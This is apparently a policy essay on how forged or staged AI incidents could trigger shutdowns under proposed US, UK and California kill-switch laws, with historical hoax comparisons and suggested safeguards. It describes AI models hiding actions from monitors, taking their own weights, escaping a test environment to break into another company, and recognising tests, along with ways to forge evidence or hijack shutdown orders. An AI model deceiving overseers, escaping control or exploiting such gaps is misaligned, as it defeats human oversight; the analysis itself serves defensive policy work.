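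The FDA had a positive laboratory test and New Zealand never did, so their different responses don't show that New Zealand was simply calmer. When the FDA had only a phone call, it released most of the fruit after three days. A clearer difference is that the New Zealand letter named an island, so the ministry could contain the threat there, and most trading partners accepted the boundary. The caller in Santiago named neither the fruit nor the ship, so the FDA had no obvious way to limit the ban once it had found cyanide.

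### Malware built to blame somebody else

The 2018 attack on the Winter Olympics in South Korea caused a real emergency, but the attackers forged evidence about who was responsible. During the opening ceremony on 9 February, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer wiped computers on the organisers' network. The stadium's Wi-Fi failed and the official website went down, so some spectators could not print their tickets. Restoring the main services took about twelve hours. Breaking into the network must have taken considerable skill and preparation, but adding the forged evidence probably took little extra work.

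Within days, researchers at different security companies had found features of the malware that pointed to North Korea, China or Russia. The most persuasive clue was in the Rich header, a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools add to a program, showing which versions of the tools were used. The security company Kaspersky found that the header in one part of the malware exactly matched one from a data-wiping program by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. Analysts would normally treat such a match as strong evidence that the same people wrote both programs.

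Kaspersky's researchers then compared the header with the rest of the program. The header listed programming tools from the late 1990s, but the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when those tools came out. They concluded that somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program to implicate North Korea. Kaspersky published this finding on 8 March, 27 days after the attack. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

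The forgery failed because the forger changed one trace and left others that contradicted it. A more careful forger could have avoided this mistake by building the malware with the old tools. Exposing the false clue did not immediately prove who had planted it.

Olympic Destroyer is the best example here of a state planting technical evidence to mislead investigators. It doesn't show that a state would fake the emergency itself, because the Russian officers wanted to do real damage and avoid blame.

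### What carries over to AI

The table compares the cases in which a threat or false signal led to a halt. It leaves out the Indian threats, for which there are no official delay figures. The Chilean threat may have been genuine.

| Case | What arrived | What stopped | For how long | What ended the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish trains, 2023 | Forged radio tones | Trains within range | Minutes, or about two and a half hours near Szczecin | Staff checked the line |
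| Waiheke, 2005 | A letter | Animals and risky goods leaving one island | 8 days | Animals stayed healthy and a second letter arrived |
| Chilean fruit, 1989 | Phone calls, then a trace of cyanide | All Chilean fruit entering the United States | 5 days | Both sides agreed on an inspection plan |
| Sri Lankan tea, 1985 | A letter | All Sri Lankan tea entering the United States | 4 months | Tests found no cyanide and no more threats came |

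The length of these halts had little to do with how convincing the warning was. The tea ban lasted far longer than the fruit ban, even though nobody found poisoned tea. One likely reason is that the FDA first had to develop a cyanide test for tea, which it could then adapt for grapes in 1989. AI companies and governments could shorten a future halt by agreeing beforehand on how to test the most likely claims.

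Fake signals that take little effort to produce are also likely to be a problem for AI, since they are worth trying even if they will probably fail. American diplomats thought the calls about fruit were a hoax, and New Zealand's police thought much the same about the letter, but both governments imposed restrictions because the possible harm was so large. Officials who fear a catastrophe from AI would probably do the same.

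Poland's experience is a strong argument for authenticating AI stop orders from the start. PKP PLK knew about the false signals before August 2023, but the old radios were already in use throughout the network, and seventeen months later nobody could say when they would be gone. Authentication would do much less to stop false warnings. A government can require a valid signature on an order to shut down a model, but it can't demand one from an anonymous engineer who warns that the model is dangerous, and some of those warnings will be true.

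The greatest difference is that officials can test a grape for cyanide but have no equivalent test for whether an AI model intends to deceive its developer. Chemists also know which substances can mislead their instruments, yet two laboratories still disagreed about the grapes, and people argued about the result for years. Specific claims about an AI system, such as a jailbreak, can be almost as easy to check as cyanide. But when the claim is about intent, a model that passes every test may be harmless, or it may have recognised that it was being tested.

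Sampling also works differently for AI models. Copies of a model are identical, so assessors can learn about all of them by examining one, whereas finding one clean grape is little evidence that the next crate is safe. But a model can receive an almost unlimited variety of requests, and a flaw that only a few requests trigger is as easy to miss as one poisoned crate among 365,000.

New Zealand officials had two further advantages over officials checking an AI model. Foot and mouth disease normally causes symptoms within 14 days, so they knew how long the animals had to stay healthy before they could consider the island safe. Nobody knows how long a model would have to behave well before officials could rule out a hidden aim. The animals also could not easily leave the island, whereas an attacker can always claim that a copy of the model escaped before anyone began checking.

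## How proposed AI shutdown laws would handle a staged incident

The order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026 relied on export-control rules that were not written for shutting down AI models. Politicians in Washington, London and Sacramento have proposed powers designed for that purpose, but none of the proposals is law yet.

One proposed shutdown law is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored it with Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Feldgoise and colleagues also link to a House bill from Thomas Kean and a Senate bill, S. 5417, as proposals to require AI kill switches.

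Lieu's bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company sells access to such systems and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Tern's developer would probably qualify. The Homeland Security secretary, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, could order the company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred.

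### The forged Tern package

The bill recognises four kinds of covered incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- behaviour that a developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
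- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Of the kinds of incident the bill covers, only the one about deaths and damage requires any harm. Ten deaths would be hard to invent, because reporters would look for the victims. Concealment and loss of control may leave no trace outside the developer's computers, so a forger would choose those. The Tern package includes both. According to its memo, Tern left the transfer out of its activity report, which would count as concealment. The logs appear to show that Tern got hold of its own weights without permission, which the bill gives as an example of loss of control.

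The bill sets no standard of proof. The secretary must consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither has to agree, and the secretary doesn't have to hear from the company first. American courts usually ask whether an agency's decision was reasonable given the evidence it had. A halt based on a convincing forgery could therefore be lawful even if someone later exposes the forgery.

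The order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. This limits what officials can order over a small incident, but it doesn't require them to order less when they are unsure the incident is real. An official who was 30% sure that Tern had escaped could order the same halt as one who was 95% sure.

The bill's power to subpoena documents, such as a network carrier's traffic records, would give the secretary a good way to check the story. But nothing requires officials to use this power before they order a halt. The only forensic review the bill requires takes place afterwards, to verify that the company has obeyed.

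The forged memo would also make lawful conduct look sinister. In it, a manager wants to hold the news until Monday. The bill would allow that delay, since companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident, but this would reassure few officials reading the leaked memo on a Friday morning.

### When an intruder makes the model misbehave

Now suppose the attacker steals a hospital group's login and tells its Tern agent to scramble the surgery schedules and leave this out of its activity report. The resulting logs are all authentic. The bill's definitions depend on what the developer or operator intended, and neither intended this, so the secretary could find that a covered incident had occurred even though Tern was only following instructions. The developer might argue that the thief was in effect the operator. The bill doesn't define "operator" and has no exception for intruders, so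 it is hard to predict whether that argument would succeed.

Colgan and colleagues use a narrower definition of loss of control, borrowed from RAND, and treat misuse by a human operator as a separate problem because the system has an owner whom officials can order to act. Writing that distinction into the bill would direct officials towards the stolen login instead of the model, but it would also force them to establish the cause before acting, while an intruder went on using Tern to disrupt operations. A safer bill would let officials act on either cause but require them to try a narrow measure first when they have evidence of an intruder.

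The bill already contains most of what such a response needs. Companies would have to be able to suspend a single account, user or pattern of use, which is about right for a stolen login. Once they received an order, they would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its operating records), so investigators could trace the commands to the hospital's account. The department would also have to consider requiring companies to be able to throttle a system, disable one of its capabilities, or move dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version would be especially useful if an attacker had poisoned the latest round of training data.

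However, the department only has to consider these graduated measures and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. If it decided against requiring backups, Tern's hospitals might have nothing to switch to.

The bill doesn't count events during structured testing as covered incidents. That would help a developer if someone leaked its drill records as evidence of a real incident, since the developer could rebut the claim by proving there was a drill. But the exclusion might also cover some real emergencies. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke into Hugging Face. The bill's definition of red-teaming (adversarial testing) requires a controlled environment, and OpenAI had lost control of its test environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that an escape from a test was still part of the test.

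### A week in which nobody has to answer

If the secretary ordered the halt at noon on Friday, Tern's developer could petition for reconsideration until noon on Sunday. The secretary would then have five days to respond, so if the developer used the whole 48 hours, it might wait until the following Friday. Tern would stay off throughout. If the secretary never answered, the petition would fail automatically, and the developer would not learn what was wrong with its evidence.

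A week is a long time to leave a forgery unexamined. In the earlier model of how long to keep checking, investigators expose more than 99.9% of the detectable fakes within two days. The model's numbers are invented, but OpenAI and Hugging Face matched up their records within about a day of OpenAI's third alert. A developer with good records should therefore file its petition within hours, because the secretary's time limit starts when the petition is filed.

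The developer would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. Appeals courts can suspend an agency's order while they consider a case, but the bill gives the court no deadline, and judges might hesitate to let a model be turned back on while the government insisted it had escaped.

The order would also not expire, and the bill doesn't list what a company must show to have it lifted. Anthropic had the same problem in June, when it spent 19 days trying to satisfy agencies that had published no criteria. The secretary would have to send Congress a report that included the determination behind the order, but the bill sets no deadline for it. The bill also exempts a company's nonpublic submissions from freedom-of-information laws. This protects trade secrets but would make it harder for outsiders to discover that officials had been fooled.

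A company that disobeyed an order would face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from Tern would take in more than the maximum penalty each day. If it was certain the evidence was forged, it might prefer to pay. The government could then ask a court to enforce the order, which would at least put the evidence in front of a judge.

Lieu said in a statement quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. The bill provides clear authority but only partly answers the questions that Frazier and Klaassen raised. It specifies who decides and allows flexibility in what to stop, but it leaves the grounds for a halt almost entirely to the secretary's judgment, which a forger would be trying to influence.

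### Britain and California

Sobel's amendment would let a British minister order the shutdown of a data centre or of the AI systems it runs. The Commons considered it alongside a large group of other amendments on 16 June (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). By late August the bill had reached the House of Lords (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026).

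| | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence required | A finding that an incident has occurred, with no standard of proof | Reasonable grounds to believe that AI contributed to a compromise posing a catastrophic risk |
| Speed | The company acts "as soon as practicable" | No time limit, but operators would hold regular emergency exercises |
| Review | The same department, then an appeals court | A report to Parliament within seven days; the High Court if the minister uses enforcement powers |
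| Restart | No rule | A post-mortem and steps to prevent a recurrence |

The British test is harder to meet. The minister needs reasonable grounds to believe that somebody or something has compromised an important computer system, that an AI system contributed, and that the result could be catastrophic. Tern's forger would also have to fabricate a threat to hospitals or national defence, and each extra claim is another chance to make a mistake. But a good enough forgery can give the minister reasonable grounds to believe something false, and acting on that belief would be lawful. The amendment also covers AI that causes harm by "non-autonomous means", so the stolen hospital login could qualify if the harm was large enough.

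The seven-day report to Parliament is an advantage over the American bill because ministers would have to give their reasons while people still remembered the event and could challenge the evidence.

The High Court could award compensation when the minister closes premises or turns off systems because of a suspected breach of the regulations. An operator that obeyed the first direction immediately could not seek compensation this way, although it might challenge the direction through ordinary judicial review. If the direction turned out to rest on a forgery, that operator would have a weaker claim than one whose systems the minister had turned off.

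Halting data centres also widens the damage. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* notes that trading systems, settlement and compliance archives may share the same infrastructure. It adds that an AI service spread over several regions may simply move its traffic elsewhere. In that case, the halt would disrupt the other systems in the data centre more than the AI service it was meant to stop.

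California has made less progress. Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that told state agencies to develop new AI safety plans. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists two ideas then under consideration: an emergency shutoff that companies would have to build, and independent assessors working inside the companies.

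The recommendations that followed on 18 November go further. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state itself could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes the power as covering systems that officials "deem dangerous". That phrase would be a poor statutory standard because it depends on officials' opinions rather than their evidence. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

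If California and the federal government both had shutdown powers, an attacker would need to convince only one of them. If a forgery had a 20% chance of fooling each government and they judged it independently, the chance that at least one would order a halt would be 36%. With five such governments, it would be 67%. The one-of-three voting rule has the same weakness. Many customers outside California would also lose Tern if a state order stopped it at its source, just as an American order about foreign nationals took Fable away from Americans.

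### The switch as a target

A forger has to deceive officials into ordering a shutdown, but a hacker who controlled the shutdown mechanism could trigger it directly. In August 2025, the chief security officer of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, wrote that kill switches in chips would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors. Nvidia has a commercial reason to oppose a feature that might put off foreign buyers, but the argument doesn't depend on its motives.

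In the debate that included Sobel's amendment, two British MPs raised the same worry about other countries' switches. One recalled that Norway and Denmark had discovered kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. The other warned that switches hidden in Chinese-made communication modules could devastate industries such as energy.

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* goes further in its headline and dismisses the scenarios behind the AI Kill Switch Act as science fiction. The summer's incidents make that dismissal hard to defend, since OpenAI's agents did break into another company. A kill switch can still be dangerous even if the emergency it is meant for is real.

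The danger of a shutdown switch depends on where it is. A switch built into every chip could end up in millions of machines, and one stolen key might stop them all. Lieu's bill would instead require companies to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users and shut the system down. Large developers can mostly do this already. Anthropic, for example, disabled two models within about five hours of receiving a letter in June. The bill would therefore create few new ways for a hacker to shut down a model.

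The government would send a shutdown order to the company, whose staff would carry it out, so a hacker would still have to impersonate the department or break into the company. The weak point is authentication. Sobel's amendment calls for secure channels and regular practice in using them, but the American bill mentions neither. A company that receives an order late at night, with $20 million a day at stake, has a reason to obey before checking that the order is real. It must then confirm to the department that it has complied, which would expose a forged order, but only after Tern had gone down.

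Congress could prevent forged orders by adding one sentence that requires the department to sign its orders cryptographically and the company to verify the signatures. Companies could also require two people to approve any shutdown of a whole model, which would make it harder for a hacker or a bribed employee to cause one. The second approval might delay the response to a real emergency by a few minutes, so it makes little sense to require it for suspending one account.

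### Why officials could not simply cut the power

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI if they had to do so tomorrow. If the companies involved refused to help, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Disconnecting a site from the internet would be no easier, because officials would have to reach many private network companies, and missing a single connection could defeat the effort. They criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide on a shutdown and neglecting how it would be carried out.

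These obstacles also protect against staged incidents. To get whole data centres shut down, an attacker would need a story that could hold up at a court hearing, where the operator could produce its own records. The delay would help if the emergency were fake, though it would be dangerous in a real one.

The protection has two large gaps. A company can always shut down voluntarily, so an attacker who convinces the developer or the data centre's owner doesn't need a court. Colgan and colleagues also acknowledge that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles if they thought civilisation was at stake. A forger therefore has a reason to make the story as frightening as possible, even though bigger claims are usually easier to check.

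In the scenario that most worries Colgan's team, a mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The adapted version, which the developer cannot control, breaks into a few hundred organisations. The firm would probably earn too little from the model to meet the $500 million threshold in Lieu's bill, so the secretary could not use the bill's emergency power against it. The power would work best on a big developer's main commercial model, where a mistaken halt would do the most harm. Lowering the threshold would cover more of the firms that might lose control of an agent, but it would also give attackers more targets.

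### Making a false halt shorter

The most valuable addition to the American bill would be an expiry date for shutdown orders. Orders would lapse after a fixed time unless the secretary renewed them, and each renewal would require evidence from someone other than whoever raised the alarm. The government would then have to show that Tern was dangerous, and the developer would no longer have to prove that no copy had escaped.

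This would also reduce the reward for faking. In the earlier example, a fake costs the attacker 1, has a 50% chance of setting off the alarm, and brings in 20 if officials then order a halt. Suppose the 20 comes from a 19-day outage like Fable's and a shorter outage brings in proportionately less. If orders based on fakes lapsed after three days, a halt would bring in about 3.2, and faking would be worthwhile only if officials acted on more than 63% of alarms, up from 10%. If the orders lapsed within 45 hours, faking would not be worthwhile even if officials acted on every alarm.

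A short seller would still profit, because share prices move in the first few hours. An attacker could also send a second forged package just before the deadline, so renewal should depend on evidence that investigators have gathered themselves. The greater danger is that overwhelmed officials might let an order lapse during a real emergency. This would be unlikely if the secretary could renew it with a signature and a short written statement of the new evidence. If the claim is about Tern's hidden intentions, 45 hours may be too little time to find such evidence, and officials could then replace the halt with a milder measure, such as blocking large outgoing transfers.

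Feldgoise and colleagues advise officials to work out where an incident comes from, who controls the relevant switch and how to verify that it worked. Somebody has to gather the evidence, and a named outside assessor could do so, starting with whether there was an incident at all. California's idea of embedding independent assessors in AI companies would suit this role because the assessors would already have access. In Britain, another amendment debated alongside Sobel's would have required the national cyber-incident team to share technical information about AI incidents with the AI Security Institute within 72 hours. The duty is sensible, but 72 hours is too slow for a decision officials might make in a day.

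An assessor should not be able to veto the first order, because one who was asleep, mistaken or compromised could block a halt in a real emergency. A better rule would require the assessor's written opinion before any renewal and require the secretary to explain any disagreement with it.

Penalties for false reports are harder to get right. Lieu's bill has none, but knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is already a crime in the United States. Prosecutors can therefore charge an American campaigner or short seller who sends forged logs to an incident desk, but they are unlikely to bring a foreign intelligence officer to trial.

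Punishing people for honest warnings that turned out to be wrong would make emergencies harder to detect. Suppose that, in the earlier example without an attacker, fear of prosecution silenced half of the honest warnings while innocent oddities continued as before. Officials would miss 55% of emergencies instead of 10%. Only 47% of the remaining alarms would be genuine, instead of 64%, so officials would also have less reason to believe them. Any new offence should therefore require proof that the person knew the evidence was false, and the law should protect engineers who make honest mistakes.

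Some staged incidents would cross borders. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. If the forged logs showed Tern's weights arriving at machines in China, American officials could ask their Chinese counterparts to check. A denial would prove little if China had staged the incident, but it would be valuable if criminals or another state had staged it to frame China. China could also use the channel to send a false warning of its own. American officials would take that more seriously than an anonymous package, but they would know who sent it and would be less likely to believe China the next time it reported a real emergency.
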